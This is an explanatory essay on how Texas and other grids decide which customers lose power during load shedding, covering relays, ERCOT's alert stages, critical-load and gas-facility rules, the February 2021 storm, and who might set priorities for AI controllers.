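# Who should decide load-shedding priorities when AI agents run grid emergencies

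## How a grid sheds load and where software already acts

Load shedding is the deliberate disconnection of some electricity customers so that demand does not exceed supply. Grid operators, which balance supply and demand across a region, order it when their other measures have run out, to prevent a collapse that would cut off everyone. Texas has a grid with no synchronous connection to its neighbours, and its regulators have published a good deal about its emergencies. The companies that run the local wires there choose which customers lose power. Whether an AI system should take over some of that choice, and who should set the priorities if one does, depends on the part of the process. One part is over in half a second, another takes half an hour, and a third happens long before the emergency, when engineers draw up lists of circuits.

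### Why supply and demand must match

The wires of a grid store almost no electricity, so generators have to produce what customers draw at the moment they draw it. The *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's grid reliability standards, likens an interconnected grid to a single large machine. All its conventional generators turn in step, and their speed sets the frequency of the current, normally 60 cycles per second, or hertz (Hz). The generators speed up when supply exceeds demand and slow down when supply falls short.

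When a large power station fails, the missing energy comes for the first few seconds from the motion of the remaining generators, thousands of tons of metal often spinning at 3,600 revolutions per minute, which slow down as they give it up. After about 3.5 seconds, their governors, which are automatic speed controls, begin to raise output, and the frequency usually settles at a new, lower level within twelve seconds. *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), a joint inquiry by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and NERC, describes this sequence. The governors can raise output only if the surviving generators have spare capacity. A 500-megawatt (MW) unit already running at 475 MW, for example, can add only 25 MW. How fast the frequency falls also depends on how much metal is spinning. The inquiry compared two Texas failures of similar size, one of 890 MW when demand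 was about 49,000 MW and one of 837 MW when demand was about 24,000 MW and far fewer generators were turning. The frequency fell more than twice as fast in the second case.

Low frequency is dangerous mainly because power plants disconnect themselves to avoid damage, which can lead to widespread blackouts, as NERC (2019) noted in a petition on frequency standards. Each plant that disconnects widens the shortfall, which lowers the frequency further and pushes more plants towards their own limits. A grid that collapses completely is also slow to restart. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which operates most of the state's grid, has estimated that recovery from a total collapse could take weeks (Skibell and Lee, 2021, *Utility data reveals uneven toll of Texas blackouts*). Operators shed load to avoid this outcome. The generators keep running during a partial blackout, so operators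 can reconnect customers by closing a switch.

The Texas settings of 2021 and 2022 show how closely the protection of generators and the disconnection of customers sit together.

| Frequency | What happens |
|---|---|
| 60 Hz | Supply and demand balance |
| 59.7 Hz | Some large customers, paid to serve as reserves, drop off automatically |
| 59.4 Hz | Generators may disconnect after nine minutes |
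| 59.3 Hz | Relays cut at least 5% of load |
| 58.9 Hz | Relays bring the cut to at least 15% |
| 58.5 Hz | Relays bring the cut to at least 25% |
| 58.4 Hz | Generators may disconnect after 30 seconds |
| 58.0 Hz | Generators may disconnect after two seconds |
| 57.5 Hz | Generators may disconnect at once |

### Relays and orders

The relays in the table carry out under-frequency load shedding. Each one measures the frequency locally and opens a circuit breaker when the reading falls below a set value, typically within half a second. They act without an order from the grid operator or approval from anyone in a control room. Texas requires relays on circuits carrying at least a quarter of all load. Utilities choose those circuits beforehand, looking for predictable demand and a wide geographic spread, according to the Public Utility Commission of Texas' *Load Shed Protocols for the Electric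 Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) Region* (2022). The commission, the state's utility regulator, estimated that it would take a sudden loss of about 6,265 MW of generation to trigger the first step of shedding, so the relays seldom act. Practice elsewhere is sometimes cruder. FERC and NERC found several small municipal systems in the Midwest and South set to drop all their load in a single step.

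When the decline is slower, an operator who sees reserves shrinking has time to order a reduction, which utilities carry out over minutes. *Existing Involuntary Load Shed Processes* (Woodfin, 2021) presents an ERCOT survey in which Texas utilities estimated that, with summer demand at 80 gigawatts (GW, thousands of megawatts), they could cut 6.3 GW within five minutes, 7.7 GW within ten, 18 GW within fifteen and 31 GW within thirty. Most of the delay comes from staff having to pass on the instruction, find feeders, drop them and keep count of how much they have shed, rather than from the switches themselves.

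Between 59.4 and 59.3 Hz in the table, the generators' nine-minute timer is running, but the first block of load-shedding relays has not yet acted. Once reserves are exhausted, only an operator's order can raise the frequency in time. In February 2021, the Texas grid spent four minutes and 23 seconds below 59.4 Hz before such orders took effect.

Manual and automatic load shedding also draw on the same circuits. If a control room opens a relay-equipped circuit manually, that circuit can't provide automatic protection if the frequency plunges later. Utilities therefore try to keep relay-equipped circuits out of manual load shedding, which leaves fewer circuits to share the outages. Since December 2021, Texas has let utilities include some of these circuits in manual shedding, as long as a quarter of load stays under relay protection. Under ERCOT's *Power Operations Bulletin # 2038* (2026),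 its operators order additional manual cuts after the relays have tripped.

### The alert stages

Operators usually declare an energy emergency alert before they order manual load shedding. The alert has three levels, and each one lets them use resources that are off limits in normal operation. The thresholds here are from ERCOT's *2026 Energy Emergency Alert Overview* (2026).

ERCOT declares level 1 when operating reserves drop below 2,500 MW and it does not expect them to recover within 30 minutes. It then brings on any remaining generation, including up to 1,220 MW of imports and up to 2,184 MW from plants that can switch between neighbouring grids.

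Level 2 begins when reserves fall below 2,000 MW, again with no recovery expected within half an hour, or when the frequency stays under 59.91 Hz for fifteen minutes. ERCOT asks the public to conserve and calls on industrial customers who have agreed to go without power in exchange for payment, which can free up to 1,000 MW. Utilities also lower the voltage slightly across their networks, which saves 1,200 to 1,300 MW without disconnecting anyone.

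ERCOT orders load shedding at level 3, when reserves are under 1,500 MW or the frequency is below 59.8 Hz for any length of time. It has done so four times: 500 MW in 1989, 1,000 MW in 2006, 4,000 MW in 2011 and 20,000 MW in 2021. In 2021 the thresholds for the three levels were lower, at 2,300, 1,750 and 1,430 MW, so ERCOT now declares each level with somewhat more reserves left.

### One order, from megawatts to feeders

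When ERCOT orders load shedding, it specifies an amount of power, such as 1,000 MW, which by its rule of thumb is about the demand of 250,000 homes at peak. The Public Utility Commission of Texas' *Power Outage Alert Criteria* defines a load-shed instruction as a directive to reduce load "by a prescribed amount", and the definition mentions no customer or neighbourhood.

The cut is first divided among transmission operators, the companies or control rooms that answer to ERCOT for parts of the network. Each takes a share equal to its percentage of the previous year's peak demand. ERCOT uses separate tables for summer and winter, according to its *Trending Topic Load Shed* (2024). On the July 2021 figures, Oncor, which serves Dallas, would have to shed about 362 MW of the 1,000 MW, CenterPoint in Houston 248 MW, the city-owned Austin Energy 36 MW, and the Lamar County cooperative less than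 1 MW.

The formula is neutral between utilities only in a narrow sense, because it counts load that a utility will be very reluctant to cut. A utility that serves several large trauma centres, or refineries connected directly to the transmission system, must still shed its full percentage, so it has to cut a larger share of its other customers' load. Many transmission operators have 20 to 30 percent of their load on circuits they class as critical, meaning those that supply a hospital, a water plant or another customer crucial to public safety.

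Then comes the step at which particular people lose power. Austin's control room has to find 36 MW, roughly 9,000 homes, and the choice of where is the utility's own. ERCOT has neither visibility into nor authority over which customers or feeders go dark, the Public Utility Commission of Texas wrote in its 2022 report. The commission's reason for leaving discretion with the utilities is that they understand their own networks better than ERCOT or the state does. (What the law asks of them in return is a separate matter.)

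Utilities make much of the choice about whose power to cut before the order arrives. They exclude critical circuits, relay circuits and dense downtown networks, where several feeders supply the same buildings and opening one of them sheds no load. Large industrial plants on the transmission system usually stay connected too, because a sudden loss of power can make their processes dangerous. In ERCOT's survey, these exclusions left about 40 percent of load available to shed at a summer peak of 80 GW, and 35 percent at a winter peak of 75 GW. Customers on the remaining circuits bear all the cuts, so protecting one more circuit increases the share that falls on the others.

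The last step is to open a breaker at a substation, which operators usually do by remote control. This cuts power to the feeder behind it. In a rotating outage, they later restore that feeder and cut off another. A common target is thirty minutes per turn, though some of the larger operators plan for several hours. Restoring a feeder can trip the breaker again, because appliances that were all off start at the same time and cause a surge, which engineers call cold load pickup.

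Software already does part of this work. The regulator found that eight of the 19 Texas transmission operators used an automated application. A staff member presses one button, and the program selects feeders within a defined area, calculates the load on each and works out when to switch them off and on in sequence. Staff watch and can take over. At six other operators, people picked the feeders one by one on a screen, one operator relied on field crews, and four used a mixture of methods. The automated programs follow lists and rules supplied by the utility, and nothing in the regulator's description suggests that they learn. They show that a machine can carry out a full rotation once someone has decided which feeders are eligible.

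### Why the feeder, and why not the smart meter

A feeder is a distribution circuit that serves hundreds or thousands of customers. Utilities usually shed load by the feeder because that is where the remote-controlled breaker is. The line branches through streets beyond the breaker, and most branches have no switch that a control room can operate.

This limits how precisely operators can choose whom to cut off. A hospital's feeder also supplies nearby houses, so those houses keep their power regardless of their own priority. Alison Silverstein, an energy consultant quoted by Skibell and Lee, described such neighbours as "essentially freeloading". Participants in ERCOT's training exercises reported that a high percentage of their feeders had at least a few critical customers, which makes it hard to find feeders that can be cut without affecting them. FERC and NERC recommended remote-controlled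 switches further down the line, so that operators could drop one branch and keep the hospital supplied. Silverstein also favoured smaller circuits.

Many smart meters can disconnect a single home by remote command, but in 2021 the system behind them was too slow. Joshua Rhodes, a grid researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, told Skibell and Lee that it could handle only "a couple thousand requests a day", when the crisis would have required millions. At 2,000 a day, switching off 9,000 Austin homes would take more than four days, and rotating the outages would require a second command to restore power to each home. FERC and NERC saw a more modest use for the meters, as a source of live data on how much load each branch carries.

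Tantalus' *TRUFlex Farmersville Case Study* (2025) reports that the small utility in Farmersville, Texas, rotated outages home by home in 2021, keeping power on for vulnerable residents and the water pumps while other customers lost it for two or three hours at a time. Tantalus sold the town its metering system, so it has an incentive to present the results favorably, and switching a small town's meters is much easier than switching a city's. If the account is right, the main limits on home-by-home rotation are communications capacity and cost, which more spending can ease. A controller able to switch individual homes would have to rank customers in far more detail than one choosing among feeders, and would need to hold data on who in each home depends on electricity.

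### AI controllers and how much they may do

An AI controller is software that uses machine learning or a language model to choose or recommend grid actions. Three designs are relevant, and the example of Austin's 36 MW shows how they differ.

A numerical optimiser starts from a table that lists each feeder, its load, a score for the harm of cutting it, and the limits that the solution may not break. An engineer can open the table and read the scores. The optimiser searches for the set of feeders whose loads add up to 36 MW at the lowest total harm. The search involves no learning, but the program becomes an AI controller when a learned model supplies some of its inputs, such as a forecast of demand on each feeder.

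A trained policy is usually a neural network that has learned on a simulated grid, from numerical rewards for good outcomes and penalties for bad ones. After training, it turns grid measurements directly into switching actions, very quickly. It may contain no explicit priority list. Any ranking it follows comes from the rewards and the emergencies simulated during training.

A language-model agent works from text. It can read alarms, the utility's procedures and the order, run other programs such as an optimiser, and write a switching plan with reasons. This makes it the most flexible of the three when something unforeseen happens, such as a school opening as a warming centre an hour ago. It is also slower and may produce different plans from the same facts. Its stated reasons may not accurately describe what produced the plan.

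How much authority a controller has is a separate question from how it works. It may propose a plan and leave a person to review it and do the switching. It may carry out the plan itself once a person approves. Or it may act alone, with people able at most to interrupt it. One approval can cover anything from a single feeder to a whole night of rotation, and the one-button applications in Texas are close to the whole-night case. Under-frequency relays already act alone, but only on a feeder and at a threshold set in advance. An AI controller acting alone could also choose the feeders during the emergency, too fast for people to have much chance to object.

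Grid operators have so far shown little interest in letting AI make critical decisions. *AI for the Grid*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, cites International Energy Agency surveys in which 70 percent of grid operators used AI for asset management and planning but only 23 percent used it in daily operations such as load forecasting. For critical decisions, they preferred software in an advisory role. Part of the difficulty, according to CSIS, is checking the output of a black box before acting on it. The time available for that check varies greatly by stage. A relay trip takes half a second, which leaves no time, and the first five minutes of a manual order leave very little, but the list of eligible feeders can be reviewed for months.

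## What the written rules say about who is cut last

Engineers list the eligible feeders under several written rules. A North American reliability standard sets out what an emergency plan must cover. In Texas, a statute divides each shortage among utilities, a state regulation names the kinds of customer that count as critical loads, and a guidance document sorts gas facilities into tiers. These texts single out some customers for protection, but none ranks customers from first to last, so the utility has to turn those protections into an order of feeders.

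### The North American standard

NERC drafted the standard on emergency operations, EOP-011-4, and FERC approved it in February 2024. According to FERC's order (Federal Register, 2024), nobody commented or protested. Transmission operators have most of the duties under the standard. Each must keep an operating plan for emergencies and submit it to its reliability coordinator (ERCOT in Texas), which is responsible for the security of the wider grid.

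The plan must provide for manual load shedding that operators can carry out fast enough to relieve the emergency. It must keep the circuits for manual shedding as separate as possible from those with automatic relays, and operators may open the relay circuits by hand only when system conditions warrant it. The plan must also keep critical loads off both kinds of circuit as far as possible.

The standard treats a load as critical only if it is "essential to the reliability of the bulk electric system", meaning the power stations and high-voltage lines. A compressor that pushes gas towards a power station qualifies, because the station stops without it. The grid can run without a hospital, so hospitals do not obviously qualify, and their priority is a matter for states and utilities.

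ERCOT's review of the plans has similar limits. As a reliability coordinator, it checks that the plans in its area are compatible with one another and do not endanger the wider grid. It does not have to consider how a plan spreads outages across a city, so a plan that always cut the same district first could pass.

The new version of the standard also requires transmission operators' plans to identify critical natural gas facilities and give them priority. Problems with gas supply were the second largest cause of generator outages in the February 2021 storm, and FERC gave this as its reason for approving the change. Balancing authorities, which match supply and demand (ERCOT in Texas), must keep the same facilities out of programmes that rely on customers to reduce their demand during extreme cold. A gas compressor that switched off under such a programme would save a little electricity but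 worsen the fuel shortage.

The rules are less clear about which gas facilities count as critical. NERC (2023) told the companies it consulted that the drafters had considered making "critical natural gas infrastructure load" a defined term but decided against it to give each company some flexibility. The strength of the protection is also open to interpretation. FERC's order describes plans that "identify and prioritize" these loads. *Extreme Weather Reliability and Compliance*, which Camacho wrote for the body that monitors compliance in Texas, describes the aim as excluding them from emergency load shedding during extreme cold. A person could treat the two descriptions as much the same, but in software an exclusion would be a hard constraint, while a priority could be a weight that a large enough gain elsewhere would override.

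Several of these provisions are not yet in force. The part on manual load shedding has applied since October 2024, but the duties to prioritise gas facilities and to keep critical loads off relay circuits take effect on April 1, 2027, according to Coyne's *Standards Update* (2026). From that date, distribution utilities that a transmission operator has called on for help must also have their own load-shedding plans. Until then, a local company can open feeders on a larger company's instruction without a plan that meets the federal standard.

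### How Texas divides the cut

ERCOT first divides a load-shedding order using seasonal shares based on past peak demand. Section 38.076 of the Texas *Utilities Code*, which the legislature added in 2021, is the legal basis for those shares.

An equal percentage cut is harder on customers whose utility has less load it can switch off. In a survey the Public Utility Commission of Texas published in 2022, one transmission operator could interrupt 25 percent of its load at a winter peak without touching critical or relay circuits, and another could interrupt 65 percent. Suppose demand were 75,000 MW and ERCOT ordered a cut of 20,000 MW, as large as the one in 2021. Each operator would have to shed the same share, roughly 27 percent of its load. The second could keep about two-fifths of its eligible load off at any one time and rotate the outages through the rest. The first would still fall short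 with every eligible feeder off, and customers on those feeders could be without power for the whole emergency.

Section 38.076 also requires utilities to give the commission and ERCOT a load-shedding plan and a list of the customers or circuits they have designated as critical. The commission may examine afterwards whether a utility followed its plan. The section doesn't specify the order in which a utility should cut its feeders.

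### Who counts as critical

The main definition of critical loads is in section 25.52 of the Texas Administrative Code, the Public Utility Commission of Texas' *Reliability and Continuity of Service*. In the March 2025 text, these are loads for which electricity is "considered crucial for the protection or maintenance of public safety". The examples are hospitals, police and fire stations, critical water and wastewater facilities, and customers with life-sustaining equipment at home. The list is open-ended, so a utility can add to it, and it does not rank the loads.

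Under the Public Utility Commission of Texas' *Critical Load Industrial Customers, Critical Load Public Safety Customers* (2018), an industrial plant may qualify as a critical load if losing power would create a dangerous or life-threatening condition on its premises. The plant, its electricity retailer and the distribution utility are supposed to agree on whether it qualifies, but if they can't, the utility decides. The same procedure applies to hospitals and other public safety customers.

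In 2025 the legislature added a requirement, in section 38.0725 of the Utilities Code, that each electric utility keep a list of "priority facilities". The list covers the public safety customers above and adds nursing homes, assisted living facilities, hospices, dialysis centres and state prisons. It must include each facility's name, type and address, but not a rank, and nothing in the section protects listed facilities from load shedding. The list is mainly used after the governor declares an emergency, when the utility must give it to the state's emergency managers.

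Several of the Texas priorities cover whose power is restored first, not who is cut last. Section 25.52 gives nursing homes, assisted living facilities, hospices and dialysis centres the same priority as hospitals when a utility restores power after an extended outage, but it doesn't give them an equal claim to stay connected. The difference matters a good deal to someone receiving dialysis. A programmer who copied the restoration list into a load-shedding controller would give these facilities a protection that the rule does not.

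### Gas facilities and their tiers

The rules cover gas facilities in more detail than any other group. In February 2021, utilities cut power to some of these facilities, and power plants then shut down for lack of fuel, Hart Energy reported when the new rules appeared. Peter Lake, the commission's chairman at the time, said that utilities would now know where the critical facilities were "for the first time ever".

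Section 38.074 of the Utilities Code requires the Public Utility Commission to cooperate with the Railroad Commission of Texas, which regulates oil and gas. The Railroad Commission's *Critical Designation of Natural Gas Infrastructure*, section 3.65 of the administrative code, designates as critical gas wells that produce more than 250,000 cubic feet a day and oil leases that produce more than 500,000 cubic feet of gas a day. It also covers processing plants, pipelines, storage sites and facilities that dispose of the salt water that comes up with the gas. It exempts oil projects that use more energy in electricity than they yield in gas. Designation applies from the first level of an energy emergency alert, before anyone sheds load.

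Operators confirm a facility's status on a form twice a year and send its details to the utility that supplies it. They can apply for critical status for a facility below the thresholds if another critical facility cannot run without it. They can also ask for a facility to be excused, for a $150 fee, if it is not on the state's map of the electricity supply chain. The grounds include that all its gas leaves Texas, or that the electric utility has already refused it critical status in writing for reasons other than faulty paperwork. So although the Railroad Commission designates the facilities, utilities appear to have some power to turn them down.

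Designated gas facilities have a stronger claim to power than most customers do. Under section 25.52, a utility "must prioritize" critical gas facilities for continued power during an energy emergency. It has discretion to choose among gas facilities and other critical loads "as circumstances require", but it must consider any guidance from the two commissions or the grid operator. The Public Utility Commission's *Guidance Document for Power Delivery and Restoration During Energy Emergencies* provides that guidance in tiers.

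| Tier | Gas wells and oil leases (thousand cubic feet a day) | Gas processing plants (million cubic feet a day) | Other facilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | None | None | Pipelines that feed gas-fired power stations, including those that can restart a dead grid; critical local gas pipelines; underground storage; transport and storage of natural gas liquids |
| 1B | 5,000 or more | 200 or more | Pipelines, compressors, control centres and saltwater disposal wells that serve these sites |
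| 2A | Over 1,000, up to 5,000 | Over 100, under 200 | As for 1B |
| 2B | Over 250, up to 1,000 | Under 100 | As for 1B |
| 3 | Under 250 | None | As for 1B, plus anything else the operator has listed as critical on its Railroad Commission form |

The tiers follow the flow of fuel, with the pipeline into the power station first because nothing upstream is useful without it, and a small well last because losing it barely changes the supply. The tiers are the closest thing Texas has to a published priority list, but the commission calls its recommendations "not mandatory or exhaustive". Utilities must consider the tiers but can depart from them, and the commission expects each utility to develop its own classes and criteria based on the features of its system.

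The thresholds would also need correcting before anyone could program them. A well that produces exactly 5,000 thousand cubic feet a day belongs to both 1B and 2A, while a processing plant at exactly 100 million cubic feet a day belongs to no tier by size. The tiers also don't fully match the Railroad Commission's rule. An oil lease that produces 300 thousand cubic feet a day falls into tier 2B, although the rule doesn't automatically designate leases of that size. An engineer with a spreadsheet can settle such cases quickly, but for a controller somebody has to settle them in advance, and the answer then applies in every emergency until someone changes it.

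Critical status does not guarantee an uninterrupted supply, even in tier 1A. The guidance, the definition of a critical gas facility and the notice that a utility sends to each operator all state this.

### Households that depend on medical equipment

A household with a ventilator counts as a critical load under section 25.52, but in practice it gets much weaker protection than that suggests.

The 2018 rule recognises two kinds of medically dependent household. In a "critical care" household, someone needs an electrical device to stay alive. In a "chronic condition" household, someone with a serious illness needs a device, or electric heating or cooling, to avoid a grave deterioration. A doctor must certify either status. The utility may check that the signature is genuine, but it may not dispute the doctor's judgement. If it hasn't processed the form within two business days, the household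 gets temporary status. Critical care status lasts two years, while chronic condition status lasts 90 days, or up to a year if the illness is lifelong.

In return, the household gets notice of interruptions and some protection against disconnection over unpaid bills, but no promise that the utility will cut its feeder last. The Public Utility Commission of Texas' *PUC Critical Care Form* (2024) tells applicants that if electricity is a necessity, "you must make other arrangements" for back-up power or some alternative. The people with the most to lose from an outage must therefore find, and presumably pay for, their own protection.

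This is partly because utilities switch whole feeders, and such households are scattered across a city. A controller able to switch individual homes could use the utility's existing register. But the register would miss anyone whose doctor never sent in the form or whose status had lapsed, and the software could not distinguish those homes from others.

### California, Great Britain and South Africa

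California publishes more of its scheme. The large utilities divide their circuits into rotating outage blocks and print each customer's block on the bill, so people can find out whether their turn is near. An outage usually lasts an hour or two before the utility moves on to the next block. The state's Public Utilities Commission, rather than each company, defines which categories of essential customer are exempt, including hospitals, police and fire services, prisons and national defence sites. Pacific Gas and Electric puts exempt circuits in their own block, number 50, and ordinary households on those circuits are exempt too. A business can also become exempt by committing to cut the load on its entire circuit by up to 15 percent whenever rotating outages occur. Households with medical equipment can get cheaper electricity and extra notice, but the equipment does not exempt them from outages.

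In Great Britain, ministers are more directly involved. The Electricity Supply Emergency Code, a government document, covers long shortages in which the government would use emergency powers to order planned disconnections by rota. The network companies assign customers to 18 lettered blocks and switch the blocks off for three hours at a time under a weekly timetable. At the lowest level of disconnection, each block would lose power about three times a week, and at higher levels more often. Some sites can apply for protection, including major hospitals, essential water works and important transport and energy facilities. A site generally needs its own dedicated supply to qualify, so that protecting it doesn't also spare its neighbours, as protecting a hospital does in Texas. A site that shares a feeder may therefore be unable to qualify, however important it is. Ordinary homes cannot get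 protected status, even if someone there relies on medical equipment.

South Africa shed load on most days of 2023. Its national standard, NRS 048-9, sets the size of the cut in numbered stages of about 1,000 MW each, so stage 4 means a cut of about 4,000 MW. The scale long ended at stage 8, but a later edition extended it to 16. The national utility, Eskom, announces the stage, and Eskom and the municipalities publish timetables that show which areas lose power at each stage and when, usually in slots of two to four hours. Large industrial customers can reduce their demand by a set percentage instead of losing supply altogether. Local authorities also have some discretion, and Cape Town has often run a lower stage than the rest of the country by drawing on its own pumped-storage plant.

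Texas has no equivalent of these timetables. Utilities there must keep details of critical gas facilities confidential, the priority facility list is confidential once it reaches the state's emergency managers, and ERCOT treats the utilities' answers to its load-shedding survey as secret infrastructure information. This secrecy has a security purpose, because a list of critical circuits would help an attacker. But residents can learn from a timetable when their own power will go off without learning where the gas compressors are. A timetable also leaves less for an AI controller to decide, because the order of the blocks is set before the emergency.

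### Where the rules run out

The Texas rules don't say how to choose between customers of equal priority. Suppose a utility has to drop one more feeder and has two left, one serving a dialysis centre and the other a large gas compressor. The dialysis patients face the more immediate danger, but if the compressor stops, a power station may lose fuel and the utility may have to cut thousands of other customers an hour later. Under the commission's guidance, utilities should prioritise public safety and wellbeing and the preservation of critical facilities, and maximise the fuel supply to power stations. These aims conflict here, and the guidance doesn't weight them. An experienced operator would use judgement and perhaps telephone the dialysis centre, but an optimiser would need a number for each feeder, which no regulator has supplied.

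The rules on fairness between neighbourhoods are general. Section 25.52 forbids a utility to "neglect" any area's reliability and specifically names rural and low-income areas. The Utilities Code prohibits "unreasonable" preference among customers of the same class. Neither provision defines an even share of load shedding.

The only numerical test is loose. No feeder with ten or more customers may have outages over 300 percent longer or more frequent than the average feeder's in two consecutive years, which allows up to four times the average. Because the test requires two bad years, a single emergency would probably not breach it, however unevenly it affected customers. According to the Public Utility Commission's 2022 report, there were also no guidelines on how long a utility could leave a customer without power during load shedding.

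Texas has since taken some steps towards planning for rotation. In 2023 the legislature ordered utilities to study how they could split up their circuits to rotate outages "more evenly across all customers and circuits" while still protecting critical facilities. They had to report by September 2024 and estimate the cost, but the law did not require even rotation. A reliability standard in the Texas Administrative Code addresses supply. It requires the expected worst hour of load shedding to stay below the amount that utilities can safely rotate, with a one percent tolerance for exceeding it, and ERCOT has to file that amount every December. The standard gives planners a reason to avoid a shortage too deep to rotate, but it doesn't help the control room decide who stays without power if one happens.

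Authority to change the order during an event is similarly diffuse. A Texas utility can change it, because its discretion extends to whatever "circumstances require". In a national emergency or local disaster it may also interrupt other customers temporarily to supply civil defence and emergency services. ERCOT and the two state commissions can issue criteria for ranking critical loads, which the utility must consider but need not follow. In the parts of Texas outside ERCOT's grid, by contrast, a utility that obeys its regional operator's directives counts as complying with the gas rule. When the governor declares an emergency, the Utilities Code lets the Public Utility Commission order companies to sell electricity to a utility that has run short, but that section gives it no power to rearrange feeders. (Federal emergency directives and new rules for data centres complicate this further,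 and both were in dispute in 2026.)

None of these rules, in Texas or elsewhere, provides for an AI controller that chooses which customers to cut. The automation that EOP-011-4 covers is the relay. For slower load shedding, the standard refers to "operator-controlled manual load shed", which implies that a person is in charge but doesn't specify how much that person must do. In Texas's one-button programs, the operator already does little more than start the program and watch it. Section 25.52 requires utilities to maintain trained and experienced staff but doesn't reserve any decision for them. As far as these rules go, a utility could let a controller reorder its feeders overnight, and the utility would still hold the discretion and have to answer for the result.

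## Texas in February 2021: how rotation stopped

Texas adopted many of its rules on gas facilities and load-shedding plans after a winter storm in February 2021. During the storm, grid operators in Texas and neighbouring states ordered the largest controlled load shedding in US history, including 20,000 MW ordered by ERCOT. Each outage was supposed to last about 45 minutes, according to The Texas Tribune. FERC and NERC reported that more than 4.5 million Texans lost power, some for up to four days, during a freeze that lasted more than six. At least 210 people died, most of them because of the outages, from causes including hypothermia, carbon monoxide poisoning and illnesses made worse by the cold.

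### The early hours of February 15

Demand on the ERCOT grid reached a winter record of 69,871 MW at 8 p.m. on February 14, while power stations were already failing because equipment froze and gas ran short. ERCOT declared level 1 of its energy emergency alert at 12:15 a.m. on February 15 and level 2 at 1:07, when it called on the industrial customers it pays to switch off. That restored normal frequency for a few minutes. At 1:20 it declared level 3 and began to order load shedding.

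| Time (a.m.) | New order | Total ordered | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:20 | 1,000 MW | 1,000 MW | 59.944 Hz |
| 1:45 | 1,000 MW | 2,000 MW | 59.820 Hz |
| 1:50 | 3,000 MW | 5,000 MW | 59.496 Hz |
| 1:55 | 3,500 MW | 8,500 MW | 59.306 Hz |
| 2:00 | 2,000 MW | 10,500 MW | Rising (59.689 Hz at 1:57) |

The first order worked, and within six minutes the frequency was back at 60 Hz. Then more than 1,500 MW of generation failed between 1:35 and 1:44, and another 1,712 MW failed in the next five minutes. The second order, to shed 1,000 MW, was far too small to offset these losses.

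The frequency fell below 59.4 Hz at 1:51 and reached its lowest point, 59.304 Hz, at 1:54. It stayed under 59.4 Hz for four minutes and 23 seconds. If it had stayed there for nine minutes, protective relays could have disconnected about 17,000 MW more generation, potentially blacking out the whole ERCOT grid. The lowest reading was only 0.004 Hz above the point at which the first block of load-shedding relays trips, and a few relays did trip, cutting 276 MW of load. If one more large generator had failed in those minutes, the whole block could have tripped, adding to the cuts operators had already ordered. FERC and NERC thought only a detailed simulation could show how far the blackout would then have spread.

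The utilities had 40 minutes between the first order and the fifth to find 10,500 MW of feeders to open, so they could have done little more than work through existing lists.

By 2:30 the grid was stable enough for ERCOT to let utilities restore 1,500 MW. But power stations kept failing through the day, and by 7 p.m. the total load shed had reached 20,000 MW. For more than two days, an average of 34,000 MW of generation was unavailable, nearly half the record winter demand. ERCOT did not tell utilities to restore the last of the load until 11:55 p.m. on February 17. Some customers waited longer because ice had damaged their lines or crews had to reconnect them by hand.

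The grid operators to the north and east, the Southwest Power Pool (SPP) and the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), also lost a lot of generation. Supply shortages led SPP to shed at most 2,718 MW and MISO 700 MW, in both cases for only hours. Together they could import nearly 13,000 MW from regions further east with milder weather. ERCOT's links to its neighbours carry little more than 1,000 MW.

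### Gas facilities that nobody had listed

Some of the feeders that utilities switched off powered gas wells and processing plants that supplied power stations. FERC and NERC found that most of the gas production and processing facilities they surveyed were not on any utility's list of critical loads. A facility had to apply for that status, and the application form excluded "field services", a term that usually covers gas producers. At least one producer had enrolled some of its sites in an ERCOT programme that switches customers off when power is short. ERCOT does not choose the feeders, and it did not foresee that its orders would reduce the fuel supply.

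The result was a feedback loop in which cutting power to a gas plant could force a generator to stop, and ERCOT then had to order more cuts. The inquiry's figures suggest that the weather was a bigger problem than this loop. Freezing and other effects of the weather caused 58 percent of the fall in gas production, while loss of power caused 23.5 percent. The second figure includes both deliberate cuts and lines brought down by the storm, because the inquiry could not separate them. Of the gas-fired generating units that had fuel supply problems, 60 percent already had them by February 14, before anyone had shed load.

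Loss of power accounted for 15 percent of the processing plants' lost output on February 14 and 21 percent on February 17, when losses were greatest. Load shedding probably explains some of that increase, but the storm was still bringing down power lines. The loop made the shortage worse, but nobody has established by how much.

Fuel shortages also caused outages for customers the rules were meant to protect. The city of Denton, north of Dallas, lost its gas supply and had to cut power to nursing homes and water pumping stations.

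Gas compressors were missing from the lists, though nobody had decided that they mattered less than houses. An operator looking for 3,000 MW to shed at 1:50 in the morning therefore had no way to tell the compressors' feeders from any others. A controller working from the same lists would have opened the same feeders, probably faster.

### The arithmetic of rotation

The second failure was that utilities ran out of feeders to rotate. In a hypothetical example, a utility's customers draw 10,000 MW. Feeders with hospitals and other critical loads carry 2,000 MW, and feeders reserved for the automatic relays carry 2,500 MW. The remaining 5,500 MW is on feeders that the utility may cut by hand.

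If every eligible feeder takes an equal turn, each is off for a share of the time equal to the order divided by the eligible load. For an order of 1,000 MW and an eligible load of 5,500 MW, that share is 18 percent, or about 11 minutes in every hour. The last column of the table shows what happens if the utility then moves 500 MW of gas facilities, and the customers who share their feeders, onto the protected list.

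| Order | Minutes dark per hour, 5,500 MW eligible | Minutes dark per hour, 5,000 MW eligible |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 MW | 11 | 12 |
| 3,000 MW | 33 | 36 |
| 5,000 MW | 55 | 60 (no rotation) |
| 5,500 MW | 60 (no rotation) | Not enough eligible load |

No utility would switch a feeder on for five minutes and then off again. With half-hour turns, an order to shed 5,000 MW gives each eligible feeder half an hour of power in every five and a half hours. At 5,500 MW, every eligible feeder is off and rotation stops. Customers on those feeders stay without power until the order shrinks, while customers on protected feeders keep their power throughout.

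Protecting gas facilities from load shedding therefore brings utilities closer to the point where they can no longer rotate outages, unless it keeps enough generators running to reduce the amount of load they are ordered to shed. FERC and NERC thought it might have that effect.

The table also overstates each feeder's time with power because it leaves out cold load pickup. Suppose a feeder draws 50% more power than usual when it comes back. Under an order to shed 5,000 MW, the utility can supply only 500 MW of its eligible load, and feeders that normally draw 333 MW would use that up. Each feeder's time with power would fall by a third, from about five and a half minutes an hour to under four.

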